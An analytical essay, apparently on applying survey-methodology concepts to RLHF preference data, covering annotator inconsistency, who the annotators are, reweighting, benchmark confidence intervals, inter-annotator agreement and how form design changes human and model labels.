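In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same reply. The other 71 compared different replies, nearly all to the same prompt, and an annotator who scores a good answer 80 and a poor one 40 isn't being inconsistent. The 65 pairs are real evidence of inconsistency, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many of the 683 pairs contained identical replies, so the true rate of inconsistency among those pairs could be anything from 9.5% upwards.

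The PluriHarms count of 240 has a similar problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful, for example because it concerned younger children. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 cases are ones where annotators rated the more harmful prompt higher by more than 15 points, as expected. The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent give a fairer test. In those pairs, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. These are still large shares for prompts that are supposed to ask for the same thing, although someone could reasonably consider "ignoring alarms" more harmful than "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms".

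The division into types is based on only 44 cases, so the 57% share of non-attitudes could easily be off by 15 points. The cases also aren't typical of PRISM. People are more likely to repeat a greeting than a long question about abortion, and 18 of the 44 were greetings, thanks and the like. The researchers classed all 18 as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a plausible preference about such exchanges. That may be right, but it means the strong link they report between content and type is largely a result of how they assigned the types. They acknowledge that the process was interpretive and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

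Some of the 44 may not be repeats over time either. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two replies from the same model at each turn, and two replies to a short message can be identical. One person thanked a model for its advice and scored the same reply both 100 and 50. They were probably looking at two copies at once, and may have scored them differently only because they thought the form called for different scores. If so, the task caused the difference, and the pair is a measurement artifact, not a non-attitude.

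Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their similar pairs, nearly three times the pooled rate of 19.9%. The two figures almost certainly come from different sets of pairs. An appendix describes a much larger PRISM pool of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The median is consistent with that pool. It is very unlikely to come from the smaller one, because an earlier draft found any inconsistency in only 26.55% of PRISM annotators, which would make the median zero. The two measures can also differ on the same pairs, because the pooled rate gives more weight to annotators with more pairs, while the median counts each annotator once. If one annotator has 96 pairs, ten of them inconsistent, and two others have two pairs each, one of them inconsistent, the pooled rate is 12% but the median annotator's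 rate is 50%.

The larger pool probably consists mostly of pairs of different models' answers to the same prompt. PRISM participants rated up to four answers to each opening prompt, giving up to six pairs per conversation and up to about 48,000 pairs across the 8,011 conversations. If most of the pool is such pairs, the 56.4% mainly shows that people scored different answers differently, as Kirk and colleagues had asked them to.

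### Do inconsistent annotators bias the results?

The most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. For this, Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure, which they calculated for each annotator and each theme, such as privacy:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same annotator's ratings

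A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the mean rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive, so their errors don't cancel out.

However, prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to include prompts ranging from benign to harmful. An annotator who gives every privacy prompt 100 therefore looks more consistent than one who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones.

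The top of the scale makes this worse, because strict annotators reach it and can't score any higher. Suppose a strict annotator gives four prompts on a serious theme 70, 90, 100 and 100, and four milder prompts 10, 20, 30 and 40. A second annotator ranks everything the same way but is 30 points more lenient, and gives the serious prompts 40, 60, 80 and 100 and the milder ones 0, 0, 0 and 10. On the serious theme the strict annotator's ratio is 0.15 and the lenient one's is 0.42. Dividing by each person's own variance corrects for someone who uses a narrow range everywhere, but not for someone who reaches 100 only on serious themes. This invented example shows that a correlation of this sort can arise without any inconsistency, but not how much of the −0.65 the effect explains, because the effect runs the other way at the bottom of the scale.

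The 18.6% figure is hard to reproduce. The appendix describes drawing five annotators at a time and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt scores above 50. Using only the more consistent annotators flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent ones flipped 11. The published figure may be the sum of the two, which is 28 verdicts, or 18.7%, but only the first 17 are an effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators. PluriHarms also includes many borderline prompts by design, and some of their verdicts would probably flip between any two halves of the annotators.

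### The replies to objections

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that better statistical models of noise wouldn't solve the problem, because a response with no information needs different treatment from one that is informative only under a particular wording. That seems right, and it doesn't depend on the disputed ratio. They also argue that current methods can't rely on errors averaging out, because systematic errors don't, just as a larger sample doesn't correct a survey's bias.

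A simpler explanation for the inconsistencies is that annotators weren't paying attention. The researchers respond that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and type of content. The wording effects in PluriHarms support this response. The link with content in PRISM adds little support, because the researchers used content to assign the types.

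The researchers accept that checkable rewards may make human feedback less important, though not yet in safety training, personalisation or evaluation. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are across RLHF data, or whether filtering the data would improve the reward model.

The cheapest proposal is to show each annotator 5% of their items twice, with at least 20 others in between. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, that adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The repeats would expose people who answer at random, but not someone who reliably reads "helpful" as "reassuring". Detecting that misreading requires asking annotators what they took the word to mean, as statistical offices do in cognitive interviews.

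## Accuracy: which people and which prompts the data represent

The representation branch of total survey error covers whether the annotators are the right people to ask, even if they understand the question perfectly. A statistical office starts by naming its target population, the group it wants to describe. For preference data, that could be a model's users, everyone its answers affect, or the adults of one country. The frame, the list of people the collector could have asked, is usually a vendor's contractors or the members of a crowdwork site. As in the unemployment survey, coverage error comes from people missing from that list, and nonresponse error comes from those who decline or drop out. Selection error arises when the people who take the work differ from the rest of the frame.

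Coverage error is the difference between the target population and the group a dataset covers. Most preference datasets have no stated target population, so their coverage error is undefined. Survey researchers who write about labelling haven't settled what the population should be either. *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology Can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) leaves open whether "population" means a model's regular users or everyone it affects. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a set of course slides, still poses this as a question for discussion.

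For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM's 1,500 original participants back after two years, and 530 took part. If people who enjoy chatbots were more likely to return, nonresponse makes the follow-up overstate how much people like chatbots.

A pool of annotators can differ from the target population without biasing the labels. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter explain that bias arises when the same traits affect both who takes the work and what they answer. In their example, a cyclist who is annoyed by cars in bike lanes may be more willing to label photos of possible violations, and also more likely to see one. Survey statisticians write this as:

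bias = covariance of willingness and label / average willingness

Here "willingness" is each person's probability of ending up in the pool. If it is unrelated to the label, the covariance is zero, and the pool causes no bias even if its makeup differs from the population's.

### Who the annotators have been

InstructGPT relied on about 40 contractors, of whom 19 answered a demographic survey. In the figures that Kirk and colleagues compiled from earlier papers, 22% of those who gave a nationality were Filipino and 22% were Bangladeshi (about four people each), while 17% were American. Nearly three quarters of the respondents were under 35.

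For HH-RLHF, 28 people supplied more than 80% of the feedback, and all of them lived in the United States. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists 115 annotators and 169,352 comparisons for the dataset. If the 80% share applies to those comparisons, the 28 people averaged nearly 5,000 each. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small annotator pools remain common and describes one that was 89.1% male with a median age of 26.

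Kirk and colleagues tried to make PRISM more representative. They recruited through Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. They sampled 300 people each in the UK and the US, matched to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world they ran 33 national studies, with quotas meant to give each region a similar share and, where possible, equal numbers of men and women. This avoided a pool made up almost entirely of Europeans and North Americans, but it couldn't reach people who weren't on Prolific. PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38, and none lived in India, China, Nigeria or Brazil. All spoke English, 65% were white and 59% had a degree.

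Several larger datasets have followed. Two vendors supplied the annotators for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Zhang and colleagues at Meta built Community Alignment in five countries. The French government runs a public comparison site, described in *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used models to turn answers to an international values survey into preference records.

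| Dataset | People | Size | Where they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | 115 | 169,352 comparisons | US, for the 28 main annotators |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 68,371 rated responses | 38 countries |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Over 6,400 | 40,476 samples | 77 countries or regions |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| compar:IA (2026) | Visitors to a public site | 250,000 votes | Mostly French speakers |
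| PLURAL (2026) | No direct annotators | About 500,000 synthetic records | Survey answers from 20 countries |

The number of countries represented is a poor measure of how evenly annotators are distributed among them. In the general-purpose part of HelpSteer3-Preference, 85% of the annotators were in the US, the UK or Canada. In the coding part, 25% were in the US, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt.

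Reported participant counts can also mislead. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* says Community Alignment had 15,000 participants, but those people answered a separate survey by the polling company YouGov. That survey was nationally representative by age, gender, education and region, and in the US also by race. The dataset came from 3,603 paid annotators. Only a subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced, and only by age, gender and ethnicity.

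PLURAL has perhaps the best claim to represent whole countries, because the survey behind it drew nationally representative samples. But a model inferred which of two chatbot answers the respondents would prefer, instead of the respondents choosing themselves, and this adds a source of measurement error. As a partial check, Agarwal and colleagues asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The participants judged answers from PLURAL-trained models more representative of their national values.

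### Does it matter who labels?

Kirk and colleagues tested this by ranking PRISM's 21 models separately for different groups. Mistral-7b rose seven places among participants in Africa, Llama-7b fell seven in Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four in the US. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance, because PRISM has only 118 participants from Africa and 60 from Asia, and even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings.

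They also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. Choices by 100 American men tended to suit the US sample less well than choices by 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Choices by 100 white Americans suited the whole sample slightly better on average, but suited non-white participants worse. A developer who checked only the average would have missed this. Even the best model for the US had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among four, so no choice could have given most people their favourite.

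There is less evidence about how the choice of people who give feedback affects the trained model. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite two studies in which classifiers made different predictions depending on whether women or men, or Asian or white annotators, had labeled the training data. For chatbots, Kirk, Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on PRISM's pooled preferences and had the 530 returning participants compare it, blind, with three others. Participants picked the pooled model's opening answer as the best 28.5% of the time, against 22.0% for the same model without PRISM training. They picked a version tuned to their own ratings 31.8% of the time, only marginally more often than the pooled one.

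This is weaker support for using diverse annotators than it first appears, because the comparison varied the amount of preference training rather than the diversity of the pool. The PRISM-trained models also wrote longer answers, and much of the pooled model's advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. An experiment that held the number of labels fixed and changed only who gave them would be more informative.

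The same study tested whether a model could stand in for missing people. GPT-4o received each participant's profile and real conversations, then predicted how that person had ranked the four models. It reproduced the overall scores almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99, though across only four models. But it identified the person's favourite only 40.1% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, and participants' own ratings matched their rankings 68.8% of the time. Simulated annotators are therefore a poor way to fill gaps in a pool, particularly for groups whose real answers nobody has collected.

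### Reweighting the labels

When a pool has the wrong mix of people, a statistical office usually adjusts it with weights. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool.

Suppose 100 annotators choose between answers X and Y. Eighty are from group A, of whom 40% prefer X, and 20 are from group B, of whom 70% do. X gets 32 votes from A and 14 from B, so it loses with 46%. If the target population is half A and half B, the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B. X then gets 32 × 0.625 = 20 weighted votes from A and 14 × 2.5 = 35 from B, so it wins with 55%. The bias formula gives the same gap of nine percentage points, because people in A were four times as likely to end up in the pool and 30 percentage points less likely to choose X.

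Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that fitted the raw votes exactly would score X 0.16 below Y, while one that fitted the weighted votes exactly would score X 0.20 above Y. Policy optimisation against these two reward models would push the language model in opposite directions.

But weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it depends heavily on the 20 people in B. A standard approximation of the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here gives 64 people instead of 100. The 95% interval around the 55% runs from about 44% to 66%, so 100 annotators are too few to be confident that X has a majority. With 1,000 annotators in the same proportions, the interval would be about 51% to 59%.

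Population-aligned instance replication (PAIR) applies this method to training data by copying labels. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) calculate the weights as above, multiply them all by a constant, and round the results to whole numbers, which set how many times each label appears. In the example, multiplying by 1.6 turns the weights into 1 and 4. Each label from B then appears four times, which gives 80 labels from each group and the same 55% for X.

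They tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets with simulated annotators of two types, one more likely than the other to call a tweet offensive. A balanced dataset had six labels of each type per tweet. An unbalanced one had six from the less sensitive type and only three from the more sensitive type, and PAIR copied those three to make the numbers equal. Models trained on the unbalanced data were worse calibrated, meaning their predicted probabilities were further from the share of annotators who had called a tweet offensive. This gap in calibration grew as the difference between the two types increased, and PAIR largely closed it. The F1 score, a measure of whether the final yes-or-no verdicts were right, barely changed, so a developer who looked only at the verdicts could easily miss the problem.

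For hate speech, which was rarer, PAIR brought no clear improvement except on the tweets that divided annotators most. The simulation also favoured PAIR, because the only systematic difference between annotators was the type that PAIR adjusted for. Real annotators differ in unrecorded ways, and some give false answers to demographic questions. Weights on age and gender do not correct a bias that comes from religion or from who chooses to do online tasks.

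Preference data add further difficulties. PAIR requires annotator identities, which the public version of HH-RLHF doesn't include. PRISM identifies its participants, but they wrote their own prompts, so copying a person's labels also copies their choice of topics. Weighting also can't represent a group that is absent from the data. PRISM has no residents of India, and the few participants who were born there and moved abroad may not share the views of those who stayed.

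### Where skill matters more than representation

Many labelling tasks call for knowledge that a representative sample of the public lacks, such as how to tell whether a proof is valid. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter accept this and put expertise ahead of representativeness for niche tasks. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software for code.

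The objection holds when competent people would give the same answer whatever their background, because group membership is then unrelated to the correct label and the selection bias disappears. The objection fails when the task also involves taste or values. A cancer specialist knows whether an answer gives the right survival rate, but has no special authority on whether patients would rather hear it in the first sentence. A developer could collect separate labels for such an answer, one on accuracy from specialists and one on delivery from a sample of patients, because asking the specialist only "which is better?" mixes the two judgments.

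PRISM's survey supports splitting the question this way. Participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter (average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100). They disagreed widely about whether a model should reflect their own values (average 54, standard deviation 26).

### Prompts and answers are samples too

The people in a pool could match a population exactly and still judge unrepresentative prompts. Wang and colleagues took their prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, two public collections of real chatbot conversations, so their sampling frame was people whose chats ended up in those collections. They then removed potentially unsafe prompts, and later any sample on which annotators differed greatly, partly because such tasks might be "overly subjective". The dataset therefore under-represents questions that divide people. PRISM has the opposite slant, because its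 designers asked for two of every six conversations to be about something controversial. Zephyr-7b ranked high on controversial topics and low on unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter point out that machine learning researchers often oversample rare cases on purpose, because a model needs enough examples to learn from. The resulting skew is reasonable in training data but a problem in an evaluation dataset if developers present the score as typical performance. If a model gets 90% of coding questions right and 60% of medical ones, it scores 84% on a test with four coding questions for every medical one and 75% on an even mix.

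The candidate answers are also a sample, and annotators can choose only from the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model produces four secular answers, the data won't record the religious user's preference. The researchers checked 21 models for answers expressing traditional values, or values centred on economic and physical security. In 60–80% of cases, four answers from the same model included none of the type in question.

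To get more varied answers, the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and with at least one security-minded answer from 30% to 53%. They then trained models to favour particular values, using PRISM's prompts. Models trained on ordinary answers beat the originals barely more often than chance, while those trained on the deliberately varied answers won about 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn such preferences from varied answers, but it didn't test whether people liked the outcome. It also shows that recruiting more diverse annotators achieves little if they all choose among near-identical answers.

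### How precise a benchmark score is

If the questions in a benchmark are a random sample of the questions that could have been in it, the standard error of the score is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of questions the model got right and n is the number of questions. For a score of 75% on 500 questions, the standard error is 1.94 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.8 points either way, from 71.2% to 78.8%. Halving the interval's width would take 2,000 questions.

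Suppose a rival scores 78% on the same 500 questions. The two intervals overlap, but both models faced the same easy and hard questions, so whether the lead is real depends on how often only one of them was right. If the rival alone was right on 30 questions and the first model alone on 15, the lead is 3 points with an interval of 2.6 points either way, so it is probably real. If the counts were 60 and 45, the lead would still be 3 points, but the interval would be 4.0 points either way and would include zero. Readers can't get these counts from the two scores, so developers need to publish results for each question.

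The simple formula often makes scores look more precise than they are. Questions that share a passage or a template aren't independent. If the 500 questions came in 100 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.2 within groups, the interval would widen from 3.8 to 5.1 points. The formula also wrongly gives a standard error of zero at a score of 100%, so scores near 100% need other methods. The interval doesn't account for wrong answer keys or for questions unlike those users ask.

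Under the European Code, statistical offices are expected to measure and document sampling error, but AI researchers do so unevenly. Wang and colleagues report their headline results, 82.4% and 73.7% on two reward model benchmarks, as single numbers. Zhang and colleagues show standard errors for their win rates, and Kirk, Liu and colleagues report 95% intervals that account for each participant making several judgments. Eckman, Ma and colleagues show the spread over five training runs, which reflects the randomness of training but not the choice of test tweets. Similar-looking error bars can therefore measure different things, so readers need to know what the researchers varied.

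## How much annotators disagree, and why

Preference data have no answer key, so developers usually check them by having several people judge the same pair of answers and counting how often they agree.

### Agreement rates

OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that the annotators who labelled the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without its screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening doesn't seem to have raised agreement.

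Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF crowdworkers about 63% of the time, a figure easily mistaken for agreement among the crowdworkers. It comes from about 320 comparisons, so chance alone could move it by five points either way. The researchers also suspected that these comparisons were a poor sample, because their reward model did worse on them than on the rest. However, the dataset leaves out every comparison in which the crowdworker chose the weakest level of preference, and agreement on those would probably have been even lower.

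Later studies report mostly similar agreement rates. In *HREF* (2024), four native English speakers with degrees judged each pair of answers. They agreed 67.0% of the time on average, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% by type of task. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs, with ties allowed.

Annotators also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons that gap could be chance. Two people will rarely agree with each other more often than each agrees with themselves, so some of the disagreement between annotators probably comes from their individual inconsistency.

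### Correcting for chance

Two people who toss coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. When both annotators choose each of two answers half the time, it is 50%. Agreement of 73% then gives a kappa of 0.46, and 63% gives 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also correct for chance and can be used with more than two annotators. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as one industry standard for strong agreement and adds that the threshold in many texts is 0.80. Preference data often fall below both. In *Can the Environment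 Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged each of 400 pairs of caregiver replies in dementia-care conversations, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.52.

Kappa can also be very low when agreement is nearly perfect. In a check of 200 items for *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all of them and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5%, but anyone who accepted everything would have agreed with the second annotator that often, so kappa is 0. Both may have been right about the 199 items they accepted, but one rejection is too little evidence to tell whether they could spot a bad item. Labels for rare harms have the same problem, while preference comparisons mostly avoid it if the order of the answers is random.

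Kappa can be misleadingly high if the publisher removes disagreement before calculating it. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Three to five annotators scored each pair of responses from −3 to 3, with no zero. Before calculating kappa, the researchers kept the three scores closest to each other and dropped the pair if even those were more than 2 apart.

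Suppose five annotators chose among the six scores by rolling dice. At least three of them would favour the same answer, and three scores on the same side are never more than 2 apart, so the rule would never drop a pair. Kappa for the remaining scores, with disagreements weighted by the squared difference in score, would be about 0.89. The real annotators clearly weren't choosing at random, because a reward model trained on their labels did well on benchmarks, but the published kappa is not evidence of this.

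Reported agreement for the earlier HelpSteer2 data varies widely with the stage at which it was measured. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), weighted kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the vendor's reviews. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which added direct preferences, kappa was 0.843 after outliers were removed and 0.878 after ties were also excluded. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) converted the individual HelpSteer2 ratings into preferences, including those for pairs left out of the release, and found agreement of 0.389.

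### What 73% agreement implies about accuracy

Agreement can be converted into accuracy under strong assumptions. Suppose each pair has one right answer, every annotator finds it with the same probability p on every pair, and their errors are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

This gives p = 0.84, so each annotator is right 84% of the time. If three annotators vote, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.93, so two extra labels per pair would remove more than half the errors.

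Annotators can disagree without making errors, because many pairs have no single right answer. If 84% of people prefer the more detailed answer in each pair and everyone reports their preference accurately, two annotators will agree 73% of the time. A vote among three annotators would record the majority's preference 93% of the time and hide the minority's.

Pairs also differ in difficulty. Suppose 46% are so clear that everyone chooses correctly, and the other 54% are so close that people choose at random. Agreement is again 73% (0.46 + 0.54/2). Each annotator is now right 73% of the time, and so is a majority of three, because on the close pairs a majority vote is still right only half the time.

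The accuracy of OpenAI's reward models is weak evidence about which case is closer to the truth. The models predicted the choices of annotators whose labels they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other annotators 69.6% of the time. A perfect reward model would reach 84% if all pairs were equally hard, but only 73% in the mixture of clear pairs and coin tosses. So either the reward models were well below the best possible accuracy, or many of the comparisons were close to coin tosses.

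Annotators' errors aren't independent. If a confident tone leads every annotator to overlook the same factual mistake, they will all agree on the wrong label. Measuring agreement can therefore reveal variation, but it can't show that the labels are right.

### Separating the sources of disagreement

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt the measurement-error models of survey research to labelling. In their model, the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t depends on the shared truth about the item, μ_j, and four other terms:

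- Item difficulty (β_j) makes an item hard for everyone. Without context, nobody can tell whether "Oh, that's just perfect" is an insult.
- Annotator tendency (ρ_i) is a stable habit that affects a person's labels across items, such as missing sarcasm.
- Situational noise (σ_ijt) comes from passing conditions such as tiredness or distraction, so the same person may label the same item differently tomorrow.
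- The fit between annotator and item (δ_ij) is a stable difference in how a person interprets an item. One person always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, and both are reporting what they think.

A developer who treats all disagreement as noise assumes that only the first three matter. The fourth replaces the single true value, μ_j, with a separate true value for each annotator, μ_j + δ_ij.

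Chew and colleagues tested the model on VariErr, a dataset of 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each choice. Two months later, the same four judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. Few datasets have this second round, which lets researchers check whether annotators still agree with their own earlier judgments.

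When the researchers first counted any label that differed from the consensus as an error, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30) or rounds (0.22). The odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others, although this is partly circular because the researchers identified ambiguity from the annotations. Sentence length and shared vocabulary explained almost none of the variation.

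They then counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. By this measure, the annotators differed greatly (1.19) and the items hardly at all (0.05). In the fitted model, a typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own labels, and one who is a standard deviation higher rejects about 21%. Part of this reversal follows from the definitions. When an item splits the annotators, some of them must depart from the consensus, but none of them has to reject their own label.

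Their diagnostic for choosing between one shared truth and individual truths uses the second round differently, by modelling whether a judge accepts a label. It splits the variation in acceptance among the items, the people who gave the labels, the judges, and particular labeller-judge pairs. If items account for most of the variation, the task behaves as if it had one truth that is sometimes hard to see. If labellers and pairs account for most of it, people seem to have stable interpretations that some colleagues share and others don't.

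The variances were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for labellers. These figures seem to give only mixed support to Chew and colleagues' conclusion that individual truths describe the task better than a shared truth. Items vary about four times as much as pairings, which favours a shared truth. The variance for judges is the largest, but it may mostly reflect how strict each judge is about accepting labels, which need not mean that they disagree about the right answer. The 16 pairings also include each annotator judging their own labels, so any tendency to agree with oneself would add to the variance for pairings. With only four annotators, all the figures for people are rough. The researchers also warn that two people may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

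The distinction still affects what a developer should spend money on. If most disagreement comes from the items, the developer should rewrite unclear items and instructions. If most comes from individual interpretations, more labels won't settle it, and the developer should keep each person's label instead of the majority's. Preference datasets rarely contain the repeated judgments that the full test needs, but a simpler split between items and annotators requires only several labels per item and a record of who gave them.

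### What people disagree about in preference data

Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement in two preference datasets, MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators preferred different answers and at least one felt strongly. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers developed ten categories of causes on one sample, then used them to sort 50 new diverging pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes.

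| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
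| What the model can do | 4% | 4% |

The table doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. They inferred the causes by reading the pairs, and two answers can differ in length without length being the reason for anyone's choice. None of the ten categories covers an annotator who misread an answer or clicked carelessly, because the category for errors is about errors in the answers. If an annotator clicked carelessly when comparing a long answer with a short one, the resulting disagreement would probably be counted as one about length. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other on the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Still, the pattern is plausible, and anyone who trains a model on these labels should at least expect a large minority to want shorter answers.

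*Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the sources of disagreement into the data, the annotators and the task. The task includes the wording of the question and the layout of the screen, both of which a developer can change easily.

### How the question and the screen change the labels

Survey researchers have known for decades that asking whether the government should "forbid" something gets different answers from asking whether it should "allow" it. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether the design of a labelling form also affects the labels people give. They randomly assigned 917 people in the US to five versions of a form for labelling hate speech and offensive language. In each version, three people labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets, using the same definitions.

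| Version of the form | Labels of hate speech | Labels of offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

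The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. The researchers suspect that it is also the most common design, because it needs the fewest clicks. When annotators went through the whole set twice, whichever question came second got fewer positive labels, perhaps because the annotators were tired. Assignment was random, so the form itself probably caused these differences. No version is obviously right, so a developer who used only one could not detect the effect.

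Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each version of the form. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. Models did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from the others, so they didn't simply learn the quirks of one form.

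The question annotators are asked also affects how often they agree on preference data. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When asked about helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. A single question probably leaves each annotator to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

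Vendors may have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues found that annotators from Scale AI tended to call one answer "better", while those from Translated more often called it only "slightly better". The two groups also worked on different prompts, so the difference could come from their training or from easier prompts that produced answers closer in quality.

### Consistent labels from models

Model annotators seem to avoid much of this disagreement. In *TaP*, they agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. They can also agree with people more closely than other people do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares models and crowdworkers with human coders on texts from 14 papers. Krippendorff's alpha with the human coders averaged 0.329 for models and 0.199 for crowdworkers. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people rated 900 chatbot responses. Alpha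 was 0.583 between OpenAI's o3 model and the average human score, but 0.320 between each person and the average of the others. The model may have had better judgment, or its labels may just have been less noisy than one person's.

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested how far consistency can be trusted. Seven models labelled the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' study under 12 task designs, with three runs of each. The designs used the same definitions but differed in whether the model saw one tweet or six at a time, answered the two questions together, and had to state its confidence.

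When the researchers repeated the same design with the same model, the median kappa was 0.91. It was 0.76 when they changed the design, and 0.54 when they compared the models' labels with the majority label of the human annotators. The share of tweets that models labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across combinations of model and design, so some of those labels must be wrong. A developer who only repeated one setup would have seen almost none of this variation. The human majority label can also be wrong, so the kappa of 0.54 doesn't measure how often the models were wrong.

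Task design affected models more than people. The share of tweets labelled offensive or hateful had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points across comparable model designs and about 3 points across the five forms people used, although the two sets of designs weren't identical. Asking about offensive and hateful content together led people to label fewer tweets as offensive, but led models to label more. Testing a form on people therefore doesn't show how a model will respond to it.

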